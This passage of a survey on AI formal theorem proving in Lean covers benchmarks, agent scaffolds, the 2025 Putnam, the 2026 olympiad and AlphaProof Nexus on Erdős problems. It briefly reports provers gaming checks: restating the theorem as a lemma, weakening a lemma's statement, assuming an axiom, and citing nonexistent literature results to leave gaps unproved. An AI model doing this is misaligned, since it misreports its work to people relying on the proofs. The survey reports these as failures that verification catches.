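These scores fit what others recorded from the official leaderboard. According to Logical Intelligence, the best score there in January 2026, apart from Aleph's, was 581 of 672, close to the 580 that ByteDance had reported. When Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) consulted the leaderboard in October 2026 for *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, it showed 100% on both tasks, the one where the answer is given and the one where the prover must find it.

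Progress was slow at first. In March 2025, Tsoukalas gave several general language models one attempt at each problem. The best, an early version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved three. Many of the failed proofs looked right but contained syntax errors, and some models confused Lean with its previous version. Tsoukalas expected the same models to solve many more problems if they could read Lean's error messages and revise their proofs.

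### How Hilbert works

Six months later, Hilbert solved 462 problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hilbert is an agent scaffold, a program that lets a language model call tools, read errors and try again. Researchers at Apple and the University of California San Diego built it because general models were much better at mathematics than at Lean. They cite an estimate, based on human grading, that such models could solve about 83% of PutnamBench in prose, while the best open prover had solved 13% in Lean.

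Varambally, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Hilbert*, combined Gemini with Goedel-Prover-V2, Lean and a search engine for Mathlib. They did not train a new model. Hilbert handles each theorem as follows:

1. Goedel-Prover-V2 makes four attempts at the whole theorem. If Lean accepts one, the work is done.
2. Otherwise, Gemini writes up to five search queries, the search engine returns the five closest Mathlib theorems for each, and Gemini keeps the relevant ones.
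3. Gemini writes a detailed prose proof and turns it into a Lean sketch, with `sorry` under each intermediate claim.
4. Gemini rewrites each claim as a separate theorem and fills the gaps in the sketch with references to these theorems. Lean checks that the theorem follows if all the parts are true.
5. Goedel-Prover-V2 makes four attempts at each part.
6. If they all fail, Gemini judges whether the part is true and correctly stated. If not, it revises the sketch.
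7. If the part looks right, Gemini tries to write a short proof of it, using Lean's error messages to correct its attempts. It gives up on a failed proof longer than 30 lines, since a part that needs so much should be split again.
8. Hilbert treats any part that is still unproved as a new theorem and returns to step 2, up to five levels deep.

Running Goedel-Prover-V2 before Gemini saves money because Goedel-Prover-V2 is cheaper to run, and any part it proves needs no separate check of whether it is true.

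A problem from a 2002 American school contest shows how splitting helps. If n is a positive integer and 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n is also an integer, then n must be 42. DeepSeek's largest prover had failed to prove this in more than 8,000 attempts, but Hilbert needed only one level of splitting. One part is to show that the sum equals (41n + 42)/(42n). Another is to show that if 41n + 42 = k · 42n for some natural number k, then k = 1, because k = 0 would make the right side zero and a k of 2 or more would make it at least 84n, which is more than 41n + 42. Setting k = 1 then gives n = 42.

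On miniF2F, Goedel-Prover-V2 alone solved about 75% of the problems with four attempts per problem. Hilbert solved 98.4% with two levels of splitting and 99.2% in its full form. Replacing Goedel-Prover-V2 with DeepSeek's much weaker 7-billion-parameter prover lowered the full version's score only to 98.4%, whereas replacing Gemini with the open model gpt-oss-120b lowered it to 90.8%. On PutnamBench, the version with gpt-oss-120b solved 88 problems, about as many as Goedel-Prover-V2 solved without Hilbert. On hard problems, the scaffold helped only if the general model was good enough to plan the proof.

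### Aleph's four runs

Aleph has a similar design. According to Logical Intelligence, general language models divide the theorem into parts, try to prove each part in Lean, and revise the plan depending on which parts succeed. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Aleph solved 668 problems. It worked through the benchmark in four runs. Each run after the first covered the problems still unsolved, plus the 12 problems from the 2025 contest once the benchmark included them.

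| Run | Spending limit per problem | Newly solved | Total cost of these | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $100 | 500 | $11,669 | $23 |
| Second | $300 | 137 | $22,875 | $167 |
| Third | $1,000 | 31 | $10,833 | $349 |
| Final | $500 | 4 | $4,336 | $1,084 |

The costs include earlier failed attempts at the same problem, except those made before its formal statement was corrected. Individual proofs cost between nine cents and $1,469 and took between two and a half minutes and 69 hours, averaging just over six hours. The last 35 problems accounted for about 30% of the $49,714 total. The proofs average 924 lines of Lean, and the longest is 7,598 lines.

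The last four problems seem to have been easier than their costs suggest. A problem that had used up the first three limits had already cost about $1,400, but no proof cost more than $1,469 in total, so the final run probably stayed well below its $500 limit. Logical Intelligence does not say which model it used for that run, but it published the result nearly eight months after the previous one, so a newer model is a likely explanation. One of the four problems probably also had a faulty statement, since the company's count of corrected statements rose from 27 to 28.

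### How far to trust the perfect score

Lean users found faulty statements on the day the benchmark was released. One was the 2008 problem about functions and denominators, which the paper used as an example. It gave the condition on f as a default value instead of a definition. Lean allows any other value in place of a default, so the theorem meant that the same functions were the answer for every possible condition, which is false. Another problem measured triangles in three-dimensional space by their volume, which is always zero. The version in use in March 2025 had a two-dimensional measure but the wrong notion of distance, so it still did not give the area, as Joseph Myers pointed out in Tsoukalas's thread.

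The 28 statements corrected during Aleph's runs make up about 4% of the benchmark. Aleph could compare each formal statement with the English original, and it found counterexamples to 15 of them. People at the company checked its corrections, and the PutnamBench team accepted them all. Since no prover could have proved the false statements, earlier systems' scores are slightly too low.

Every statement now has a proof, so none of them can be false. However, a statement can be true but easier than the original problem, like the two that inflated DeepSeek's count. Such faults are harder to notice because provers solve the flawed statements without trouble, so some may remain.

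The budgets are also hard to compare. The leaderboard lists Hilbert with 1,840 attempts, while Logical Intelligence says Aleph makes one attempt per problem in each run. In *Anthropic in IMO/Putnam/PutnamBench/Erdos ?* (Xue, 2026), another thread on the Lean server, Jason Rute explains that the two systems work similarly and are both expensive, but their developers count attempts differently. Some count every call to a language model, and others count a whole run as one attempt, even if it makes thousands of calls. Aleph's successful proofs took 2,538 Lean checks on average.

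Aleph's 672 also combines four runs over about nine months, during which the company switched to more expensive models, so it is not the score of one fixed system. Ganguly and colleagues have a cleaner result. They built a scaffold around Anthropic's Fable 5, a general model, without training it further, and their system solved 669 of the 672 problems in one run.

Logical Intelligence ran Aleph itself and submitted the results to the PutnamBench team for verification before they appeared on the leaderboard. Anyone who has the proofs can recheck the number of solved problems in Lean, but readers have to trust the company for the times and costs. Because the benchmark's maintainers discourage publishing proofs, outsiders rely largely on the maintainers to check them.

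Memorization is harder to rule out. The problems go back to 1962, and books and websites contain prose solutions to many of them. Ralph Furman suspected that the 1988 problem about composite numbers was in language models' training data, because they found the right substitution so quickly. But when he rephrased the problem and removed its name, most of the models still solved it. Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that their model's training data may have included prose solutions to some of the problems.

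Even with a known solution, a prover still has to write hundreds of lines of Lean. The perfect score is therefore strong evidence that AI systems can turn undergraduate competition arguments into formal proofs, but weaker evidence that they can find those arguments themselves, which a new contest tests better.

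## General language models with access to Lean: the 2025 Putnam and the 2026 olympiad

The Putnam competition of December 6, 2025 gave provers twelve problems without published solutions. AxiomProver, from the startup Axiom Math, proved eight in Lean before the exam ended and the other four over the next few days. Three more systems proved all twelve in the following months, using general-purpose models such as Claude and Gemini without extra training for Lean. Hilbert had also used a general model to plan its proofs, but it left much of the Lean to a specialized prover. In the newer systems, as in Aleph, general models both plan the proofs and write the Lean.

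### From a prose plan to a Lean proof

*LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical loop, run with Google's general model Gemini 3.1 Pro. Given a formal statement, Gemini first writes a proof in prose and translates it into Lean. If Lean rejects the translation, Gemini reads the errors, uses a search engine to look up theorems in Mathlib, and revises. If that fails, it drafts a plan built around lemmas and turns it into a Lean sketch, much as Hilbert does. The loop then restarts for each lemma, beginning with a prose proof. If a plan fails, LEAP goes back and tries another.

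LEAP keeps all its goals and plans in one graph. If two plans need the same lemma, they share a single entry, so LEAP proves it only once. Gemini can also add lemmas that no current plan uses but that might help later. Kung and colleagues tested a version in which branches did not share lemmas. That version solved 34 of 60 olympiad-style problems, and the full version solved 42.

Lean can accept a sketch that makes no progress toward a proof, so LEAP uses a separate call to the model to judge whether the proposed lemmas are easier than the theorem. Without this review, LEAP failed on Putnam problem A5 in all eight attempts. In one attempt, Gemini unfolded some definitions to get a lemma, then folded them back to get a second one identical to the statement two levels up, and Lean accepted both steps.

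*MerLean-Prover* (Li, Zhu and Ren, 2026) gives each call to the model one small task. One call edits the plan, another writes Lean for a single lemma, and a third answers a yes-or-no question about the result without seeing the reasoning behind it. In a proof of a theorem of Burnside about permutation groups, Lean accepted one lemma, but a checking call found that the model had weakened the lemma's statement. The planner rewrote the lemma and added another to supply what was missing. The plan eventually grew from 6 statements to 32.

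### The 2025 Putnam

An official proctor sent Axiom the problems after each session began, according to Axiom Math's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026). Eight complete solutions would be worth 80 points, compared with the best student's score of 110 and a median of 2. Nobody graded AxiomProver's proofs as exam answers, but Axiom published the Lean files with a command that rechecks them.

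AxiomProver can also translate problems into Lean (Axios, *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, 2026), whereas people translated the problems for AlphaProof and Aristotle.

Some of the proofs contained ideas that Axiom's mathematicians had missed. Problem A4 asks for the smallest k for which 2,025 matrices of size k × k can be arranged in a circle so that two different ones commute (AB = BA) exactly when they are neighbors. The mathematicians had found only makeshift constructions for up to ten matrices. AxiomProver made each matrix a projection onto a line. Two such projections commute only if their lines are equal or perpendicular, so it is enough to find 2,025 lines in three-dimensional space, each perpendicular only to its two neighbors. Such lines exist, and the answer is 3.

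The system also solved A3, a combinatorial game that Axiom had thought out of reach. Alice and Bob start from a string of zeros and take turns changing one digit by 1, using only the digits 0, 1 and 2 and never repeating a string. Whoever cannot move loses. Bob can win by always switching the first nonzero digit between 1 and 2. This rule pairs up all strings except the starting one, so whenever Alice reaches a new string, its partner is still unused. A Lean proof can use this rule instead of checking every possible game.

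The formal proof of A5 is much longer than the argument behind it. The task is to find which patterns of rises and falls fit the most arrangements of the numbers 1 to n. For n = 3, the pattern "rise, rise" fits only 1, 2, 3, while "rise, fall" fits both 1, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 1. The answer is the two patterns that alternate between rises and falls.

Axiom's mathematicians and AxiomProver used the same idea. The numbers 1 and n can stand only at an end of the row or where the pattern turns. Cutting the row at one of them leaves two shorter rows that don't affect each other. Adding up the possibilities for every cut counts each arrangement twice, once for 1 and once for n. An alternating pattern turns everywhere and its pieces alternate too, so by induction every term in the sum is as large as it can be, while any other pattern is missing at least one term.

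The Lean proof has 2,054 lines, 52 theorems and 3,074 tactics. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* lists 518 minutes and 9.1 million tokens for the problem, one of the four that the system solved after the exam.

The times on this list cannot be how long Axiom waited on the day. AxiomProver solved B1 and B5 during the exam, yet the list gives 270 and 354 minutes for them, and their session lasted only 180. The figures may add up the time of agents that worked in parallel, or they may come from later runs. They are therefore a shaky basis for comparing speeds, as Kung and colleagues and Li and colleagues both do:

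| System | Models | Minutes for all 12 | Minutes for A5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AxiomProver | Axiom's own system | 2,682 | 518 |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2 | 3,889 | 2,040 |
| LEAP | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 822 | 122 |
| MerLean-Prover | Claude Opus 4.7 | 789 | 235 |

LEAP had two runs at each problem and needed both for A5. Both LEAP and MerLean-Prover also used newer models than Numina did, and solutions to the problems were public by then. Memorized solutions would not have been enough, however, since Gemini 3.1 Pro without a scaffold proved none of the twelve problems in 128 attempts at each.

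The dispute over Numina-Lean-Agent was about how much people had helped. Liu (2026) announced the result on the Lean community's chat server on January 20, in *Numina-Lean-Agent solves 12 problems on Putnam2025*. Joseph Myers noticed that the team's paper gave different budgets for different problems and described a special mechanism for A5. He wrote that the result would look much more like a collaboration between people and AI if people had chosen these settings after watching earlier attempts.

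Liu replied that the team had calculated the budgets after finishing the proofs, and that the agent had decided on its own to move part of A5 into a separate file. This answers the objection about A5, but leaves open how many runs there were and whether the team changed the system between them. One of the models Liu names, GPT-5.2, came out five days after the exam, so the team cannot have fixed the announced system before the exam.

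In the same thread, Eric Wieser tried the public demo on a theorem he wanted for Mathlib, and the demo stopped looking for a proof and assumed an axiom. Wieser suspected that his statement was wrong, and Myers confirmed this, so there may have been no proof to find. An agent that can add axioms still needs the check that MerLean-Prover runs on every finished proof, which allows only Lean's three standard axioms.

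The approach also works outside Lean. Claude Opus 4.6 proved ten of the twelve problems in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq.

### The 2026 olympiad

The Chinese companies RedNote and Huawei both announced that their systems, which write proofs in prose, earned full marks at the July 2026 IMO in Shanghai. Chen reports that RedNote's model, dots-note-3.0, was still in beta and was the lightest of a family of three. Seven of the 666 students scored the full 42 points, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). Five had done so the year before, so the contest was probably not much easier than usual.

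The companies received the problems after the students had taken the exam and had to submit their answers by a deadline. RedNote said the rules forbade human intervention and that it had submitted its solutions to the IMO's organizers for grading. The score for Huawei's system, Celia, comes from the company's own announcement.

AxiomProver proved all six problems in Lean, so a human check is needed only for the formal statements.

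Deedy Das also tested four systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom and the Chinese company Moonshot AI, outside the IMO's official grading. He reported 42 points for each. Das is a partner at Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that has invested in Anthropic. Even so, the olympiad can no longer distinguish the leading systems. No AI results from the next Putnam, on December 5, 2026, had appeared as of that date.

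### A harder test on Lean's own website

Lean's website hosts a benchmark of much harder theorems, lean-eval. According to lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, a typical problem has a public prose proof, and stating it in Lean takes Mathlib's definitions and perhaps a page of additions. The benchmark therefore mainly tests whether a system can formalize a known argument. The organizers hoped that public models would be unable to solve most of the problems at launch. They usually dropped a problem if Aristotle could solve it in a single query, which puts Aristotle at a disadvantage in the ranking.

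By November 23, 2026, AxiomProver was in first place with 264 problems solved. The solved problems listed by lean-eval include the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, that a set in space containing a unit line segment in every direction must have dimension 3. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved it in 2025. The list also includes John Milnor's discovery of a seven-dimensional space that can be deformed into an ordinary sphere if creases are allowed, but not if the deformation must be smooth.

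A program checks each submission, and readability does not count. Participants decide what to submit, so a low rank may mean only that a team has tried few problems.

### How much the scaffold adds

Kung and colleagues built a benchmark, Lean-IMO-Bench, that helps separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. It has 60 olympiad-style problems that experts translated into Lean by hand, split evenly between a basic and an advanced set. In the table, the two models without a scaffold had 128 attempts at each problem, and the other systems had two runs.

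| System | Model | Basic | Advanced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scaffold | Goedel-Prover-V2 | 3 | 0 | 5% |
| No scaffold | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 | 12% |
| Hilbert | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Goedel-Prover-V2 | 11 | 2 | 22% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13 | 7 | 33% |
| Aristotle | Harmonic's own models | 23 | 6 | 48% |
| Numina-Lean-Agent | Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 13 | 60% |
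| LEAP | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25 | 17 | 70% |

Kung and colleagues say LEAP raised the success rate from under 10% to 70%. The starting figure depends on how one counts attempts, since Gemini alone succeeded in about 2% of single attempts but solved 12% of the problems at least once in 128 attempts. LEAP solved every algebra and number theory problem, and the 18 problems it missed were all in geometry or combinatorics.

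With the same model, LEAP solved 42 problems and Numina's scaffold solved 20. Adding Claude Opus 4.5 to Numina's scaffold raised its total to 36, so changing the model mattered almost as much on this benchmark as changing the scaffold. The comparison may favor LEAP, because LEAP's developers adapted Numina's scaffold to run on Gemini alone.

Part of the gain comes from reading error messages. Gemini solved 11 of the basic problems with one attempt and up to 20 corrections, compared with six in 128 independent attempts. Giving it a correct prose proof to translate did not raise the 128-attempt score, so its main difficulty was writing the Lean proof. Goedel-Prover-V2 gained nothing from the corrections.

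Ordinary coding agents get this kind of feedback but have no special program for dividing up proofs. On FormalQualBench, a set of 23 theorems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams, Claude Code solved four and OpenAI's Codex five. MerLean-Prover solved ten, one of them 40 minutes over the four-hour limit. Li and colleagues took the coding agents' scores from a public leaderboard, so those agents may have used older models, which would exaggerate the effect of MerLean-Prover's scaffold. One set of added tools raised Claude Code's score from four to five, and another lowered it to three.

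Li and colleagues also ran their scaffold with smaller models on four of the theorems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 proved all four, as Opus had, but more slowly. Haiku 4.5, which is smaller still, proved only two. One of its proofs needed a plan of nine statements, compared with three for Opus, and cost $26 instead of $14, even though Haiku's price per token is much lower.

Tsoukalas and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, tested a minimal agent on research problems. The agent only alternated between writing Lean and checking it. It solved the open problems posed by Erdős that a more elaborate agent had solved, but cost more on the hardest ones. A strong model in a simple loop can therefore solve some open problems, and an elaborate scaffold may help most by lowering the cost of difficult proofs.

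Scaffolds help with prose proofs too. With Huang and Yang's cycle of checking and revision, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 each solved five of the six 2025 olympiad problems. Without the cycle, they scored between 21% and 38%, even when the researchers took the best of 32 answers.

Better models can make some of this extra work unnecessary. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, had thirty experts grade prose solutions to ten problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven by itself for $36. ProofCouncil, a scaffold around the same model, solved nine for $1,888. ProofCouncil had solved seven in the previous round for $3,200, so GPT-6 Astra alone matched the scaffold's earlier score at about a ninetieth of the cost.

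Extra computing did not make up for a weaker model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had earned full marks in Das's olympiad test. A system built on it used about $2,000 of computing in the October round, but every solution it submitted contained major errors.

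## AlphaProof Nexus and open problems

A contest problem has a known solution that takes a few hours at most, and its setters have checked the wording. An open problem may be false, so a prover has to try to refute it as well as prove it. Its shortest proof may be a paragraph or a thousand pages, and in rare cases Lean's axioms may not settle it either way. The formal statement may also misstate the problem, and there is no known proof to formalize as a check.

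In May 2026, Google DeepMind published the first large trial of formal proof search on open problems. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran AlphaProof Nexus on 353 open problems, stated in Lean, from a catalog of questions by Paul Erdős and his collaborators. It settled nine of them, or 2.5%, for a few hundred dollars each. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures (8.9%) from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public database of number sequences.

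In earlier research, AI systems mostly used Lean to check proofs that people or language models had already found in prose. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that still works this way and turned two papers on Erdős problems into 258 checked lemmas and theorems. AlphaProof Nexus instead searches for the proof in Lean from the start.

### Four agents

The agents receive a Lean file that states the target theorem, with `sorry` in place of its proof and markers around the parts they may edit. For yes-or-no questions, they can also set the answer to true or false.

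In the basic agent, several copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro work on the file independently. Each copy edits the proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. If gaps remain at the end of a session, the copy adds its findings to the file as a comment, and a new session starts from that file. All copies stop when one finishes a proof.

The second agent adds AlphaProof as a tool. Gemini can send AlphaProof an unproved goal, and AlphaProof runs a short tree search that returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message. The third agent does not use AlphaProof, but its copies share a pool of unfinished proof sketches and build on each other's work. The strongest agent uses both AlphaProof and a shared pool of sketches.

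Lean reports only whether a proof sketch compiles and which gaps remain, so the unfinished sketches in the pool must be ranked another way. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, compares seven sketches at a time for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and a program converts these rankings into Elo ratings, as used in chess. The agent then picks from the 64 highest-rated sketches. It scales their ratings to between 0 and 1 and adds a bonus for rarely picked sketches, as AlphaProof's search does for tactics. After 100 picks, a sketch that has never been picked gets a bonus of 2, which outweighs any difference in scaled ratings.

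Problem 125 shows how Gemini and AlphaProof divide the work. Let A be the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and B the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The question is whether the sums a + b, with a in A and b in B, have positive lower density, meaning that their share of the numbers up to N stays above a fixed positive level once N is large. In an example run, Gemini set the answer to false and divided the proof into four goals, and AlphaProof proved three of them. Gemini assessed the fourth as too big and split it, starting with a lemma that some powers of 3 and 4 have a ratio close to 1. AlphaProof then proved all the remaining parts.

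### What the nine results settled

The team used all 353 Erdős statements that were in Formal Conjectures, an open collection of Lean statements, in early February 2026, and gave the strongest agent up to 3,000 sessions on each. The collection often splits a problem into parts or includes variants, so the nine statements cover fewer than nine problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) count seven problems, of which four were clearly resolved: 26, 125, 152 and 846. Thomas Bloom runs the website that catalogs the Erdős problems.

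| Problem | What the agent proved | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| 12 (two statements) | A set can be fairly dense even if no element divides the sum of two larger ones. | One of three parts is open. |
| 26 | A variant by Tenenbaum is false. | Nothing, but Erdős's own question already had a simple counterexample. |
| 125 | The sums described above have lower density zero. | Their upper density is unknown. |
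| 138 | The gaps between van der Waerden numbers grow without limit. | The main question is open. |
| 152 | If all sums of two elements of a large set differ, many of those sums have no neighbor among the others. | Nothing. |
| 741 (two statements) | Some sets can be split so that both halves keep a property of their sums, and others cannot. | One reading of the word "density" is open. |
| 846 | A conjecture about points with no three on a line is false. | Nothing. |

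The team also ran the agent on problems from working mathematicians. Aarhus University says its mathematician Gergely Bérczi was the first to use the system in research and helped identify suitable problems. The agent solved two of four open problems in algebraic geometry, one of which had been open for about 15 years. In optimization, the team let the agent change an algorithm's step sizes as well as the proof, and it found step sizes that guarantee faster convergence.

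### One proof in full

The proof for problem 138 is short enough to follow completely. The van der Waerden number W(k) is the smallest N for which every way of coloring the numbers from 1 to N red or blue produces k evenly spaced numbers of the same color. For example, W(3) is 9. Coloring the numbers from 1 to 8 red, red, blue, blue, red, red, blue, blue avoids three evenly spaced numbers of the same color, but no coloring of the numbers from 1 to 9 avoids them.

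The question, which dates from 1981, is whether W(k + 1) − W(k) grows without limit. The agent proved that the difference is always at least k:

1. Start with a coloring of the numbers up to W(k) − 1 that has no k evenly spaced numbers of one color. The definition of W(k) guarantees that one exists.
2. Add the next k numbers one at a time. Color each one red, unless that would complete k + 1 evenly spaced red numbers. In that case, color it blue.
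3. Suppose that at some number n, blue would also complete such a sequence. Then k red numbers with some spacing r lead up to n, and so do k blue numbers with some spacing b.
4. The original coloring had no such sequence of length k, so each of these two must contain an added number. Its last member, n − r or n − b, is therefore an added number too. Only k numbers were added, including n, so r and b are at most k − 1.
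5. Going back b steps along the red sequence leads to n − rb. Going back r steps along the blue sequence leads to the same number, which would have to be both red and blue. This is impossible, so the coloring never gets stuck.

For instance, let k = 4, n = 20, r = 2 and b = 3. The red numbers would be 12, 14, 16 and 18, and the blue numbers would be 8, 11, 14 and 17. Both lists contain 14.

The longer coloring covers W(k) + k − 1 numbers without k + 1 evenly spaced numbers of one color, so W(k + 1) is at least W(k) + k. This bound is weak, since it gives only W(4) ≥ 12, while the true value is 35. The main question of problem 138 is whether the kth root of W(k) grows without limit, and proving that it does would require a much stronger lower bound.

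### How much the extra machinery helped

The team had chosen the strongest agent because simple loops did badly on contest problems while it was planning the study. Afterwards, it ran the basic agent 100 times on each of the nine statements, and that agent proved all of them. Even a proof that fits in a paragraph can be among the more expensive to find. The strongest agent was two to five times cheaper on problems 125 and 138, but only about half as cost-efficient as the simpler agents on the other four statements in the main comparison.

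The language model was essential. Neither AlphaProof alone, with about 64 TPU hours per problem, nor the basic agent with smaller Gemini models solved any of the nine. But this comparison covers only statements that the strongest agent had already solved. Tsoukalas and colleagues did not run the basic agent on the 344 that the strongest agent failed to solve, so it might have solved some of them. The costs per solution also exclude the money spent on those 344 failed attempts.

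In failed attempts, the agent often moved the whole difficulty into one lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, and left its proof as `sorry`. Telling it not to do this did not help. It also left lemmas unproved, describing them as known results from the literature, and the team found that these results did not exist. A reader might have accepted such a citation in a prose proof, but the gap stays visible in Lean.

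A test on the OEIS conjectures gives stronger evidence for simple agents. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) gave newer general models the same 492 conjectures, with basic tools and a limit of $50 per conjecture. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 (30%), more than three times as many as AlphaProof Nexus, at a similar average cost of about $10 per success. With a $200 limit, Claude Fable 5 settled 44 of a random sample of 100. Neither a more complex agent loop nor access to 476,000 mathematics papers improved the results.

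Opus 4.8 came out about three months after Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the better model probably explains much of the gain. The score may also be somewhat too high, because Adamczewski did not review the statements and thinks some are probably faulty, which would tend to make them easier to prove. In Google DeepMind's study, the agent first had to prove that each formal definition produced the right opening terms of its sequence, and people reviewed all 44 solved conjectures.

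### New, already known or misstated

A proof that passes Lean's check can still address a problem that had already been solved, or prove the wrong statement. Three earlier Erdős cases, all involving Harmonic's Aristotle, show the possible outcomes.

Problem 728 was open when GPT-5.2 Pro wrote a proof in January 2026, which Aristotle then formalized. Liu's notes on AI in mathematical research describe the problem as minor and the methods as known. Problem 397 was proved and formalized the same way, but it turned out to be a question from China's 2012 olympiad selection test. The website had listed it as open only because nobody had noticed that the two problems were the same.

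The mathematician Boris Alexeev gave Aristotle a formal statement of problem 124 from Formal Conjectures that mistakenly included an extra assumption. A proof that relied on this assumption would have settled only a special case. According to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper on the collection, Aristotle's proof didn't use it, so the result still held.

Two of AlphaProof Nexus's nine results also began with the wrong statement. The formal versions of problem 125 and the first part of problem 741 used natural density, which exists only if a set's share of the numbers up to N approaches a limit as N grows. After the agent settled these versions, the team changed them to use lower and upper density, and the agent settled those too. In another case, the agent solved a problem from Ben Green's list of open questions for real-valued functions, but Green replied that he had meant complex-valued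 ones. The agent could not immediately solve that version. Numerical experiments then suggested a counterexample, which the team formalized and the agent proved correct.

Such errors are common. By late 2026, Formal Conjectures held 1,642 open conjectures among its 7,559 statements, and contributors had corrected 291 faulty statements. More than four fifths of these were translation errors, in which the Lean version did not match a clear source. In an audit of 100 statements, mostly of solved problems and simpler facts, the team found 14 that did not match their sources. Seven of these were still valid problems at least as hard as intended, and four were impossible to prove. Only three were weaker than intended, an error that could give a prover undeserved credit.

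Earlier solutions are harder to count because they are scattered across the literature. At the end of October 2025, Bloom's website listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open. Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, in a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), report that GPT-5 helped find published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved. They note that mathematicians had wasted effort on problems that others had already solved, so these searches were useful in themselves.

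According to *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that writes proofs in prose, addressed 13 of 700 problems listed as open, but eight of the answers were already in the literature and only five seemed new. In a fixed set of 100 statements listed as open in Formal Conjectures, 17 had been relabelled as solved by late 2026, including three that had been solved all along.

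Even a new proof may be close to older work. After AlphaProof Nexus solved problem 12, readers noticed that a small change to a construction in the original 1970 paper would have answered the same two questions. The solution to problem 846 also follows from an argument that Reiher, Rödl and Sales published in 2024, and an OpenAI model found the result independently.

### A harder list

Bloom has criticized the use of his website as a measure of AI progress, because its problems vary in difficulty, importance and the effort people have put into them. Many of those that AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to familiar techniques. For FrontierMath Erdős, he chose the most difficult and interesting of the 652 problems still open, requiring that a human solution to any of them merit a paper in a high-level journal. The benchmark consists of 68 Lean statements covering 65 problems,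 and Bloom reviewed the statements that the team had translated automatically.

Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each statement, limited to $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two statements (3%). The other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, settled none. At Astra's success rate, a solution costs about $10,000 on average, including failed attempts.

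With larger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra settled three more problems. One was problem 1, from 1931, which Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of n positive integers in which every subset has a different sum. Powers of two, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}, have this property, but so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, which has a smaller largest element. Erdős conjectured that the largest element must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that no such fraction exists. It first did so during the benchmark run, but at a cost of $405, so the result did not count toward the score.

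### What a low success rate means

GPT-6 Astra's 3% is more impressive than AlphaProof Nexus's 2.5% because it comes from a list of deliberately hard problems, whereas AlphaProof Nexus was tested on whatever volunteers had formalized. The OEIS scores of 30% and 44% are much higher partly because Gemini had picked conjectures that were not famous and looked suitable for automated proving. For 47% of these conjectures, the OEIS lists no links or references on the underlying sequence.

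Success also varied mostly between problems, so a 3% success rate doesn't mean that each problem has a 3% chance of being solved. GPT-6 Astra solved problem 74 in all six of its attempts and problem 126 in all four, but solved none of 56 other statements in 172 attempts. It solved two statements in only one of three attempts each, so luck matters for some problems.

An unsolved problem is not necessarily hard, either, because a model may find the right argument and then exhaust its budget rebuilding background theory that Mathlib lacks. *A Taste of the Bitter Lesson in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) tested a newer prover, h1, on six of the statements that AlphaProof Nexus had solved. h1 solved five, but every attempt on problem 125 exceeded Lean's time limits. Failures can also go out of date quickly. Google DeepMind's first runs on the fixed set of 100 open statements, with modest budgets,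 solved none, but 13 of the 100 later received formal proofs.

A success rate also doesn't show which problems were solved. Bloom singles out the AI solutions to problems 90, 146 and 183, each famous in its field and the subject of numerous papers. Problem 90 is the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026.

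## Research proofs checked in Lean: Fermat's Last Theorem and the new theorems of 2026

Unlike AlphaProof Nexus's results, most of the famous theorems that AI systems put into Lean in 2026 began as arguments in ordinary mathematical language. The phrase "checked in Lean" can therefore refer to three different tasks:

| Task | What is new | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Translating a known human proof | The Lean version | Kepler conjecture, Fermat's Last Theorem, classification of finite simple groups |
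| Checking a new proof first found in prose | The theorem, with a Lean version to confirm it | Many papers in OpenAI's October 2026 release, probably the Riemann hypothesis |
| Finding a proof by formal search | The theorem and its Lean proof together | AlphaProof Nexus's Erdős and OEIS results |

The finished file looks much the same in all three cases, so only the people who ran the system can say which task it performed.

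### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Around 1637, Pierre de Fermat wrote that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents translated a simplified version of that proof into Lean in 11 days. Anthropic calls the result the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem.

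The argument is a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ for some prime p of at least 5. (Mathematicians settled the exponents 3 and 4 long ago, which leaves only these primes.) With the numbers in a suitable order, the equation y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ) then defines an elliptic curve with very unusual properties, the Frey curve.
2. Barry Mazur's work shows that a certain structure built from this curve's points of order p, its mod p representation, does not break into smaller pieces.
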